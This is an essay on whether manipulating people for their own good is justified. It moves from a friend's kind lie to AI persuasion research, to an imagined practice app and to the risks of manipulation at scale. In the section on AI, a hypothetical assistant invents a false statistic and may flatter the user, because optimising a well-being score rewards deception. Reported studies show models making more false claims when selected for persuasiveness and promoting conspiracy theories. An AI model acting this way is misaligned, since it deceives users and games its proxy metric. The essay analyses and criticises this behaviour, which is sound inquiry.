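Dowding and Oprea use the test to measure how manipulative an influence is, not whether it is justified. To judge a public policy, they would also compare a nudge with the likely alternatives, which may be more manipulative, and weigh autonomy and welfare as the people affected do. A mildly manipulative nudge might then be acceptable in a country whose average citizen cares more about welfare, but not in one where the average citizen cares more about autonomy. This is reasonable for a policy that must treat everyone alike, but it can subject citizens who are far from average to a nudge that their own weights would rule out. Theo had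 to consider only one person's weights, and he could have asked her what they were.

| Condition | What it can do | Theo's lie to Dana | The doctor's sandwich for Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, likely benefit | Outweigh the wrong | Fails if only averting a disaster is enough | Probably meets it |
| No honest alternative | Needed for outweighing | Fails | Fails unless she has already told him plainly |
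| Prior consent | Remove the wrong | Fails | Meets it only if he asked for this and hasn't changed his mind |
| Target not competent to decide | Remove the need for the target's permission | Fails | Fails for now |
| Relationship allows it | Remove or reduce the wrong | Fails | Fails |
| Influencer could disclose it | Show how manipulative it is | Fails badly | Doubtful |

### Using manipulation against manipulation

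Health campaigners often have a defence that Theo lacks, which is that someone else has already manipulated their audience. Wilkinson, in *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, describes an advertisement that California's health department paid for. At a black-tie party, a glamorous man lights a cigarette as a beautiful woman walks towards him. The cigarette wilts, and she walks away. The same thing happens to three more men, and a voice says researchers now think cigarettes are a leading cause of impotence. The advertisement plays on male fears and blurs the difference between being a leading cause of impotence and being likely to cause it. But tobacco companies had already spent years portraying smoking as manly and sexy.

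Wilkinson thinks such "counter-manipulation" may not reduce people's autonomy. It may free them from the original manipulation, because smokers faced with two sets of tricks may start to think for themselves, stop believing either side, grow warier or stop paying attention. Or it may replace one manipulation with another, so that men who smoked because of a cowboy now quit because they are convinced that smoking will make them impotent. These men are as independent as they were before, and healthier. If the two outcomes are equal in autonomy, health can decide which is better.

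Wilkinson limits this defence. Campaigners should free people from manipulation, if they can, rather than manipulate them again. Their methods must be no worse than their opponents', and lying about health is worse than showing a cowboy in a wordless cigarette advertisement. Health isn't always what matters most, even to the person concerned. Smokers might also have come to their senses if campaigners had left them alone, and Wilkinson supposes nobody knows how often this happens. Campaigners who meet all these conditions still risk losing the public's trust and encouraging a regrettable practice.

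The defence also fails where there is no earlier manipulation to counter. As far as Wilkinson knows, nobody has successfully manipulated women into avoiding breast screening, so a screening campaign that plays on maternal guilt can't be defended as restoring a balance. The same objection applies to part of the audience for the California advertisement. A man who had never found smoking glamorous was free of manipulation until he saw the advertisement, so it had nothing to counter in his case.

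Wilkinson admits he is drawn to the view that even counter-manipulation fails to respect people, and that two wrongs don't make a right. Whether this view is correct depends largely on why manipulation is wrong. If it is wrong because of what people lose by it, they may lose nothing more through counter-manipulation. If it is wrong because of how the manipulator treats them, the tobacco company's contempt for smokers doesn't entitle anyone else to treat them the same way, though a large gain in health may still outweigh the wrong.

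Suppose Dana had avoided the cello because a jealous former classmate told her that adults who return to an instrument always make fools of themselves. Theo would then have had a false claim to counter, but he could have done so by telling her it wasn't true.

### What people think of kind liars

People often lie to help others. Psychologists call lies told for the hearer's benefit "prosocial". *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) cites a study in which over 55 per cent of doctors had described a prognosis more positively than was warranted, and over 10 per cent had told patients an outright lie. Levine and Schweitzer ran three experiments on how people judge those who tell prosocial lies.

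The experiments used a "Number Game" in which a sender learns that a computer has picked the number 4, then tells a receiver, truthfully or not, which number it picked. The receiver has no other information and usually chooses the number in the message. In the first experiment, a correct choice paid the sender $2 and the receiver nothing, while a wrong choice paid the sender $1.75 and the receiver $1. So by lying, a sender could give up 25 cents to get the receiver a dollar. Participants learned what one sender had done and rated that sender's morality from 1 to 7.

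| Situation | Participants in the experiment | Liar's rating | Honest sender's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lie helps receiver, costs sender | 196 | 5.03 | 4.30 |
| Second experiment: same choice, but chance may reverse the message | 211 | 4.80 | 4.31 |
| Third experiment: lie helps receiver | 269 | 4.88 | 3.90 |
| Third experiment: lie makes no difference to receiver | 269 | 3.62 | 4.64 |

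Participants therefore thought better of kind liars than of people whose honesty left the receiver with nothing. They still disapproved of lying, since a pointless lie that hurt nobody lowered a sender's rating by about a point. The second experiment also included senders who could help the receiver by telling the truth, and the published averages imply that they scored about 5.6, well above the kind liars. We would expect roughly this pattern if people think that kindness can outweigh the wrong of a lie but doesn't remove it.

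In the second experiment, the computer sometimes reversed messages, so a sender who meant to help might fail to help. This made no difference to the ratings. If people judged Theo the same way, his good intentions would improve his reputation, but the thirty years of music would not.

The ratings don't separate justifying a lie from excusing the liar. In the first two experiments, Levine and Schweitzer averaged answers about whether the sender was a good person with answers about whether the decision was ethical, and the third scale also mixed the two. Someone who thought the lie was wrong but the liar was a good person could have given the same score as someone who thought the lie was right.

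The game also leaves out most of what is difficult about Theo's case. Almost everyone would rather have a dollar than nothing, so the liar doesn't have to guess what is good for the receiver. *Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) examined lies that do require such a guess, in seven studies with 2,260 participants. It found that people appreciated lies that unequivocally benefited them but penalised liars who had only assumed that the lie was in the deceived person's interests. People thought these liars didn't mean well, had violated their autonomy and had misjudged what they wanted.

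Lupoli and colleagues also report that the dislike remained even when the lie gave people the outcome they preferred. Liars who explained their good intentions repaired only some of the damage. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the research, *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, people were sensitive to whether a liar understood their preferences or only assumed them. Theo knows Dana well, which might soften her reaction, but she had never told him she wanted to play enough for him to lie about it.

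Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, report four experiments in which kind lies made people trust the liar's good will more and the liar's integrity less. If Dana discovered the truth, she might still trust Theo to care about her but stop believing what he says. People may have good reason to worry about a kind liar's integrity, because they can't always tell a helpful lie from a harmful one. *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023) presents evidence that people regard some prosocial lies as ethical but think it more important to avoid harmful lies. They therefore approve of those who tell the truth without first working out whom it will hurt.

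None of these results can establish whether a lie is right or wrong. Most doctors once thought it proper to hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient, but a survey recording that opinion would not have justified it. Observers who rate a stranger playing for a dollar may also be poor judges of a friend's betrayal.

The experiments are more useful where an ethical condition depends on what people actually want. Groll lets us assume that others authorise a kindness if we have good reason to think they would welcome it, and Blumenthal-Barby asks what the target's attitude would be. Lupoli and colleagues' evidence on both points suggests that a liar may presume consent when the benefit is indisputable, but not when he is guessing at it.

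Even then, a finding about most people is only a starting point for deciding how to treat one person. One surgical patient may prefer comforting half-truths, while another wants every number. In *When Is It OK to Tell a Well-Meaning Lie?*, Greenberg, Levine and Lupoli (2018) advise anyone considering a lie to ask whether the other person will really be better off in the long run, and to check what that person needs from them. Theo could have followed this advice without revealing anything by asking Dana, months earlier, whether she would ever forgive a friend who tricked her for her own good.

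## Can an AI system manipulate people for their own good?

Theo knows what he did. Now suppose Dana downloads an app for lapsed musicians, made by a company that sincerely wants its users to be happier. When she has skipped practice for three days, the app's AI assistant tells her that players who miss a fourth day almost never come back. This is false, but it worries Dana into getting her cello out, and she has a lovely evening. Nobody at the company wrote that message or asked for anything like it. The assistant produced it because similar messages had got other users playing.

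If Theo had said the same thing knowing it was false, he would have manipulated her. It is less clear that anybody manipulated her here, because most of us think of manipulation as something people do on purpose.

### Does anyone have to mean it?

Marcia Baron thinks that a manipulator must intend to get someone to do something, and must care too little about that person as an agent in how they do it. Kate Manne broadly agrees but says that the intention can be unconscious. On either view, the assistant manipulated Dana only if it has intentions of some kind, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether any machine could have them.

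Jessica Pepp and three co-authors look for ways round this problem in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). One way is to say that manipulation needs no intention. Barnhill's definition, for example, mentions only what happens to the target's beliefs, desires and emotions. Allen Wood thinks that advertising, as an institution, can manipulate people without any person or group being the manipulator. On this approach, Facebook's advertising algorithm manipulates a user if it makes her want shoes she can't afford.

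This seems to cover too much. Pepp and her co-authors imagine Jane, who has a superstitious fear of stepping on cracks and mistakes a thin streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and an unwarranted fear, but it would be odd to say that it manipulated her. Pepp and her co-authors consider accepting that it did manipulate her. A better reply seems to be that the mud would have been there whether or not it frightened anyone. By contrast, the algorithm shows someone an advertisement because of the effect it predicts the advertisement will have on her, and Dana received the assistant's false warning for the same sort of reason.

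Another option is to say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, as a crime scene can "suggest" that there was a struggle. It is useful to treat the scene rather like a witness, though nobody thinks it is trying to tell us anything. Or, if we need the concept of manipulation to identify and resist certain kinds of influence, and machines now exert them, we have a reason to revise the concept to include machines. Pepp and her co-authors tentatively prefer this last approach. Dana could complain about the false warning on any of these views, but none of them settles who is to blame.

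The obvious candidate is the company. If it had told the assistant to frighten users, the assistant would be its tool, much as a forged letter is a forger's tool. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that AI systems may learn manipulative behaviour without their designers intending it. It notes that developers often train systems to imitate human data, and people's writing contains plenty of manipulation. The company might still have been careless, like a manager who tells his sales staff that he doesn't mind how they meet their targets. He hasn't asked them to lie, but he should have foreseen that they might.

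### Choosing a method because it works

Klenk makes carelessness the core of manipulation. In his account, an honest persuader chooses a method because it reveals reasons, meaning that it helps the other person see the reasons she has and act on them. If it didn't, he would use a different method. A manipulator chooses a method because it works, and if it also reveals reasons, that isn't why he uses it. Klenk compares this to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false.

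Klenk adds a second condition, that the method must actually reveal reasons. Taken literally, this makes an honest teacher a manipulator if her explanation only confuses the class, so the first condition is more useful. The first condition also suits machines, because it concerns what would have happened in other circumstances, which we can judge without settling whether the assistant has a mind. The assistant would plainly still have sent its message if the message had revealed no reasons to Dana, because the message was false and the assistant sent it anyway.

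This account matters most when the influence is benevolent. If a chatbot talks pensioners into bad investments, we can explain what is wrong in several ways. They lose money, somebody else gets it, and that person probably knew what was going on. In Dana's case nobody is greedy, nobody meant to deceive her, and she had a good evening. Most of the usual signs of manipulation are missing, and only the way the assistant came to choose its message remains.

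On Klenk's account, whether the company manipulates people doesn't depend on whether its aim is good. He mentions a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. She can avoid manipulating passers-by without caring about them. But a company that cares deeply about its users still manipulates them if it lets its product do whatever gets results. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, therefore warns that AI persuasion aimed at healthier behaviour, better learning or emotional well-being may still use manipulative means.

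In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk also approaches the problem from the target's side. He argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice, however small, explains it in the right way. Othello's belief that his wife was unfaithful would be just as flawed if Iago had been a cyborg. It would still be manipulated if she really had been unfaithful, since Othello could say that he had reached the truth in a bad way. Dana could say the same about her practice, even if she agrees that she ought to have been practising. But she would have to show that the false warning was an injustice to her, and it is hard to see how it could be unless someone, presumably the company, owed her the truth.

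### How a well-being score can reward a lie

We can follow how such a message might get chosen without anyone wanting it. Suppose the company works like this:

1. It asks its users every week how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 100, and keeps a record of the messages they received.
2. It trains a second AI model on these records to predict how much a given message will raise a given user's score.
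3. When Dana skips practice, the assistant drafts several messages, and the second model rates each of them.
4. The assistant sends the one with the highest rating.
5. Dana's next answer goes into the records, and the company trains the model again.

On the third evening, the ratings might be these:

| Draft message | Is it honest? | Predicted rise in Dana's score |
|---|---|---|
| She said she misses playing with others, and a local quartet wants a cellist | Yes | 2 |
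| Ten minutes would be enough tonight | Yes | 3 |
| The assistant is sad that it won't hear her play | No, it feigns a feeling | 4 |
| Players who miss a fourth day almost never come back | No, it is invented | 5 |

The assistant sends the last message. Although no step in the process favours lying, none checks for it. After a thousand evenings like this, the second model would have learned that alarming statistics work on people like Dana, and it would rate them even higher.

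If the message about the quartet had scored 6, the assistant would have sent that one instead. Klenk's account implies that it would still have been manipulating Dana, since it would have chosen the message for its score. It seems odd to call that message manipulative, because it would have given her a true and relevant reason to play. But it seems quite reasonable to say that Dana shouldn't trust the assistant, which is much like a friend who gives good advice only until a lie becomes more useful.

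The company could discard every false draft before rating the rest. That would be a great improvement, but the assistant could still choose true facts that leave a misleading impression, or bring up Dana's old teacher on evenings when she feels low. The score is also a problem because it records what Dana says about her life, so the assistant might raise it by flattering her just before the weekly question.

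*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a selection process much like this one, but aimed at persuasion. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's political opinions. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open-source models, this moved people's opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, though nobody had asked for less accuracy.

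Those are small changes, and the falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The inaccuracy may have accompanied something else that persuaded people. So a company that selects for results could deceive its users without gaining anything from the deception.

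Ordinary training may create similar pressures. Many developers train their models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that this may reward models for manipulating users. It also reports that products designed to keep people engaged, such as some AI companions, can foster psychological dependence. A company that aimed for users' well-being instead of engagement would have a better goal, but it would still need a way to stop the system from pursuing that goal by bad means.

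### How far conversation changes people's minds

Hackenburg and colleagues' selection test was part of the largest of these experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade them of a set position, and the researchers then compared the participants' opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

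The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 percentage points, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. The larger GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5, and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. In a one-month follow-up for GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point to the average shift in opinion, although people often worry that AI will work out each person's weak spots. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence helped much more, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values worked less well than facts.

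The models often got facts wrong, so they were not simply arguing well. Overall, 81 per cent of their claims were more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

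The conversations took the form of argument, because people heard claims they could consider and reject. But they lasted nine minutes on average, and hardly anyone could check 22 claims in that time. If a friend supported his advice with that many claims and seven were wrong, we would call him careless with the truth even if we liked his conclusion. By Klenk's standard, the models that picked each reply for its predicted effect were manipulating people, whereas a trickery account would call this manipulation only if somebody meant to mislead them.

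Other experiments also show how strong the influence can be. *International AI Safety Report* describes one with 1,242 people in which AI systems shifted beliefs about trivia answers by 17 points, while other people shifted them by 9. In another, 108 people worked on realistic tasks, and an AI trying to sabotage their work raised their error rate by 40 points. This was plainly manipulation, and it tested behaviour as well as opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports an effect on political behaviour too, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now persuades better than skilled humans. But Bengio and colleagues caution that evidence from outside the laboratory is still limited.

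### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The closest thing to a test of benevolent persuasion is a 2024 study in which Thomas Costello and his colleagues had GPT-4 talk with 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. After three rounds of conversation, their belief had fallen by 16.5 points on average, and the effect persisted two months later. Many psychologists had assumed a short conversation couldn't do this, because they thought such beliefs served needs that had little to do with evidence.

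Participants in the experiment thought they would be talking with a neutral AI, but it had instructions to change their minds. Perhaps they lowered their guard because they thought it was neutral, or perhaps they liked having someone listen patiently. If so, the benefit depended partly on a misleading set-up.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these possibilities with 2,193 Americans by removing one possible cause at a time. Some participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and others were told to expect a debate. In other conversations, the AI was instructed to inform rather than persuade, or to keep its replies short. The second of the two experiments used the newer GPT-5.2 and replaced the conversation with a single message written for each participant. The AI still reduced belief in all these versions. Only telling the AI to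 persuade people without facts or arguments substantially weakened the effect.

This looks like rational persuasion. It also weakens the case for hiding the AI's purpose. If people change their minds just as readily when they know that purpose, a benevolent persuader can hardly call concealment a last resort. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might persuade as well as the AI if they had the same evidence ready. The AI's main advantage may be that it can answer an obscure claim about the melting point of steel as easily as one about the moon landing.

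Long-established conspiracy theories have usually attracted many rebuttals that an AI can learn from, but new ones have not. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) therefore tested conversations soon after the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events too. Whether that counts as good argument depends on how much anyone knew at the time, because a confident rebuttal on the first day could be right by luck.

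### The same methods in the other direction

A persuader who can talk people out of a false belief may also be able to talk them into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI then argued for or against that theory. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100, in the first three experiments.

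| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them. Although about nine in ten of the theories were false, participants thought the AI arguing for a theory gave them more new information and better arguments than the AI arguing against one, and they rated the two as about equally unbiased. So people's sense that they heard a good argument is poor evidence that they did.

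The results also fit the idea that manipulation fails to track reasons. Without the instruction about accuracy, the conversation would have moved people about as far in either direction, so some ended up closer to the truth because of the side someone had chosen for the AI to argue. With the instruction, the AI lost about two-thirds of its power to promote the theories but kept nearly all of its power to debunk them, so its influence depended much more on which side the evidence supported.

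It didn't depend entirely on that. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points, even though only about 6 per cent of the AI's claims were clearly false. Presumably some of the true claims misled people through what they left out, as Theo could mislead Dana by showing her only two of the three studies. A company that checks its assistant's statements one by one would miss such omissions.

When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Debunking moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when the AI promoted a theory. Costello and colleagues also used a benchmark called the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation to measure how often the models tried to persuade people as instructed. The standard GPT-4o tried in 97 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory,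 while GPT-5.2, in the fourth experiment, almost always refused. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour, at least in its more blatant forms.

### From beliefs to habits

Most of these experiments measured what people believe. That is useful for vaccines, which some people avoid because of false beliefs, but when Dana skips practice, she already believes that she should play. People who want to exercise more or save for retirement are often in the same position. Another fact may do little for them, so a system that selects for results might favor guilt and false urgency if they work better. The finding that facts persuade best is therefore less reassuring about a fitness app than about a political chatbot.

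Klenk discusses such an app in an interview reported by Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum in *Manipulation and the ethics of generative AI*. He thinks that manipulating people into keeping to an exercise plan or eating better can be justified by its good effects but is "never morally neutral", and that designers should first ask whether they need manipulation at all. He is also involved in building an AI assistant that recommends healthy habits to couples who want a child, and his team is interviewing these couples about what they would regard as manipulation. The interviews are sensible, but Klenk notes that people might not object to manipulation because someone has manipulated them into thinking it is fine.

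He also worries that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems will get worse at judging for themselves. If the assistant reminds Dana every evening for two years, she may play more than she would have alone and be less able to keep playing when the company closes.

### Building AI to help people flourish

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI safety work has concentrated on preventing harm. They compare it to the part of psychology that studies mental illness, which can't by itself tell us what a good life is. They propose developing AI that remains safe and also actively supports human and ecological flourishing.

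One argument is that giving people what they prefer can be bad for them. Users may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. An AI that served their well-being would sometimes have to resist what they want now for the sake of long-term goals they have stated. It would act like a good doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client and offers guidance but leaves the final choice to her.

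Laukkonen and colleagues see that this could turn into paternalism, especially if a system has hidden values and pushes everyone towards them. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. People who just want an AI that follows instructions should be able to have one. They also call for many centres of oversight, so that no single company decides what a good life is.

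This is a good answer to whose ends the AI should serve. It would rule out an assistant that decided by itself that a contented Dana needed more music in her life. It gives less guidance about means. Dana authorised the app to get her playing again, and it still lied to her. Someone who asks a friend to help her stop smoking hasn't agreed to let him forge a letter from her doctor. Laukkonen and colleagues do list, among the questions researchers have neglected, how users can meaningfully consent and how training can avoid "degenerating into manipulation, flattery, or homogenized moralizing".

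A stated goal can also go out of date. A man who told an assistant in January that he wanted to run a marathon may have other priorities by June. If the system treats every change of mind as a passing impulse, it will hold him to a goal he no longer has while appearing to have his consent.

The proposed measurements need similar care. Good evidence about flourishing takes years to collect, so Laukkonen and colleagues suggest measuring quicker signs, such as whether people feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others. Researchers can reasonably measure these signs, but using them as training targets is risky, because a system could make Dana *feel* more autonomous by persuading her that its ideas were hers.

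Another of their suggestions, which is harder to cheat, is to count an AI as successful if it helps someone complete a task while building their skills to do it without help. This is how Callard describes good teachers, and it addresses Klenk's worry about dependence. The company could turn off Dana's reminders for a month and then check whether she still plays. An assistant that had relied on frightening her would probably do badly on this test.

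The company could ask her about means as well as ends when she signs up, including whether the assistant may nag her, mention her old teacher, keep quiet about discouraging research, or invent statistics. She might well agree to the nagging, and she would almost certainly refuse the invented statistics. An assistant that kept to her answers would have fewer messages to choose from, and on some evenings she would not play the cello.

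## Is benevolent manipulation worse when it reaches millions?

When Theo lies to Dana, he deceives one cellist. If the practice app's assistant finds an invented statistic that works, it may send it to everyone who skips practice. Many people feel that this is worse, even if the app means as well as Theo does and is right as often. They could have any of four things in mind:

- It wrongs more people.
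- Its mistakes affect many people at once.
- It makes people's lives more alike.
- It gives power to whoever controls the system.

These can come apart. A chain letter, for example, can mislead thousands of people without giving anyone power over them.

### Counting the people

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Nobody knows how many people AI systems manipulate for their own good, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose an assistant with that many users steers 1 per cent of them each week towards something it treats as good for them, and that for 5 per cent of those people the thing is actually bad:

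- 1.2 billion × 1% = 12 million people steered
- 12 million × 5% = 600,000 people steered towards something bad

Over a year, the number of people harmed could range from 600,000, if the same people are harmed every week, to 31.2 million, if different people are harmed each week.

If manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, the assistant wrongs 600,000 people a week. But most explanations of why manipulation is wrong imply that it can wrong even people who benefit from it, in which case the assistant wrongs all 12 million.

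Friends would wrong just as many people if they steered 1 per cent of the same population each week and made mistakes at the same rate, so these large numbers don't show that the assistant is worse than people's friends. The assistant adds to the total only if it manipulates people whom nobody would otherwise have manipulated. It probably does, since few people have a friend who checks every evening whether they have practised.

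Dana's complaint doesn't grow with the number of users either. If a pickpocket robs forty people on a train, each has lost one wallet. But the decision by those in charge does get worse as the number grows. A manager who approves a false label for 12 million jars of honey does something worse than a stallholder who lies about one jar, though each buyer loses the same amount.

### One mistake, many people

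Suppose that each week 12 million people take advice from 12 million different friends, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The number harmed would be within about 2,300 of 600,000 nearly every week. A single system with the same error rate could produce quite different patterns.

| Who advises the 12 million | Harmed in most weeks | Harmed in a bad week | Weekly average |
|---|---|---|---|
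| Independent friends | About 600,000, of all kinds | About 600,000 | 600,000 |
| One system that is always wrong about one kind of person | 600,000, all of that kind | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| One system that gives everyone the same advice and is wrong one week in twenty | None | 12 million | 600,000 |

Anyone who cares only about the average should be indifferent between these cases. But physiotherapists could probably cope with 600,000 extra sore wrists, and they couldn't cope with 12 million.

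A mistake that everyone shares is also harder to learn from. If some friends tell cellists to play through the pain and others tell them to rest, a doctor can eventually compare the two groups. If everyone who asks is told to play through it, she has no suitable comparison group, because people who never asked may differ in other ways. The company could solve this by withholding the advice from a random tenth of its users.

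A mistake that affects many people at once is sometimes easier to notice. If twelve million people got sore wrists in the same week, it would be on the news, while friends can pass on bad advice unnoticed for decades. The comparison group matters most when the harm is hard to distinguish from ordinary life, for example if the assistant's users all became slightly lonelier.

Researchers call this kind of dependence on one system "monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. So users might do worse collectively by relying on the assistant instead of their friends, even if each user is right to prefer it.

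The problem would be smaller if different companies' systems made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to test whether they do. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

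Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty firms hiring for the same job, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of these applicants presumably didn't suit the job, but the result suggests that someone misjudged by one system can't count on the next one to do better.

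How much of this agreement is excessive depends on how much one would expect anyway. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree often because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Kim and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this problem by looking only at wrong answers, though models may still agree on a wrong answer that nearly everyone finds tempting.

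A similar doubt applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared the errors that older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But he measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event gives everyone who missed it an error in the same direction. Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT came out. He found none, but with 179 questions he had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

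### Are AI systems making people more alike?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models averaged between 71 and 82 per cent similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will look similar anyway. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent scored above 80 per cent. Pairs from the original study did so two to three times as often, so the shared request explains only part of the similarity, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

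Parikh (2026) avoids this dispute in *The One-Word Census* by asking 105 models for single words. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time. In an older survey of American students, 31 per cent thought of oak first. Across 20 such categories, the most popular answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of people's. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the categories. One exception was countries, because most of the students named their own.

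The models' answers affect people only if people adopt them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an AI model. Those who had the model write much of the text produced similar essays, and the share of their essays that took no side was 69 per cent higher than among people without AI. Those who could use the model but did so lightly or not at all wrote essays about as varied as the control group's.

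The heavy users chose to rely on the AI, and perhaps people with no firm opinion were happier to let it write. But Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models edit 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The edits pushed the essays towards supporting the cars, and sometimes changed a student's conclusion when the researchers had asked only for grammar corrections. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), however, summarises an analysis of 880,000 texts in which the writing became simpler and more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

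An AI's effect on people's choices depends largely on whether it suggests or decides. In *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), 348 people picked films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. When an AI sorted the lists, people's picks were about as unusual and varied as when the order was random. But when a generic AI agent picked for them, the choices were far more mainstream than their own (d = 2.20).

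An agent that had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history instead made more unusual choices than the person did (d = 0.74), but these appealed to a narrower range of personalities. In Matz and colleagues' other study, which used the Facebook pages that 1,000 people followed, both kinds of agent leaned slightly towards popular pages (d = 0.21 and 0.08). So personalisation can keep Dana's choices different from her neighbours' while narrowing them each week towards what already suits her personality.

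Hardly any of this is manipulation, since nobody was trying to make people alike. But a benevolent assistant would run on the same kind of model. If it decided that a lonely man needed a hobby, it might well suggest the same one it suggests to many other lonely people.

### An orchestra of cellos

When a good is the same for everyone, little is lost if everyone pursues it, as when a whole town stops smoking. More is lost if, as Raz believed, there are many valuable ways of life that no one person can combine. A woman can't practise for six hours a day and also bring up four foster children, and it may be impossible to say which life is better. An assistant that steered everybody into one of these lives could leave each person with a good life while the other valuable ways of life disappeared.

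If each person's life is as good as it would have been, who loses? Part of the answer is that people differ, so a life that suits the average user will suit many others badly. People also depend on others living differently. If an app found that lapsed musicians report the greatest satisfaction with the cello and steered them all to it, Dana would soon have nobody to play quartets with. Her niece would also grow up seeing fewer kinds of life that she might want for herself.

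In *On Liberty*, Mill defends "experiments of living" as a way to find out which lives are worth having. If manipulation leads everyone to make the same experiment, a mistake about what is good becomes hard to notice because there are no other ways of living to compare it with.

These losses are real but gradual, and the evidence doesn't show that AI has caused them. How much is lost also depends on what people would do without AI. Fashion, school and television already push people towards the same things, and an assistant that noticed an accountant's love of medieval bells could encourage that interest instead.

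### A kind master

A slave whose master is kind may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. Republican political philosophers, of whom Philip Pettit is the best known, conclude that such a person is unfree even if the master never interferes. They call his condition domination. Applied to an AI company, the argument goes like this:

1. People are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with their choices.
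2. Manipulating someone is a way of interfering with her choices.
3. A company that can steer its users however it likes, and answers to nobody for it, has such power over them.
4. So its users are less than free, even if it steers them only towards good things, or never steers them at all.

In the worked example, the assistant steers 12 million people in a week. According to the argument from domination, the other 1.188 billion also have a complaint, because they too depend on the company's good will.

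Theo could also lie to Dana whenever he liked, but she has much more hold over him than over the company. If the power to lie to someone were enough for domination, everyone with a friend would be dominated. Dana could lie to Theo just as easily, complain to their mutual friends, or stop seeing him, and he would mind. If she stopped using the company's product, it would lose one user in 1.2 billion.

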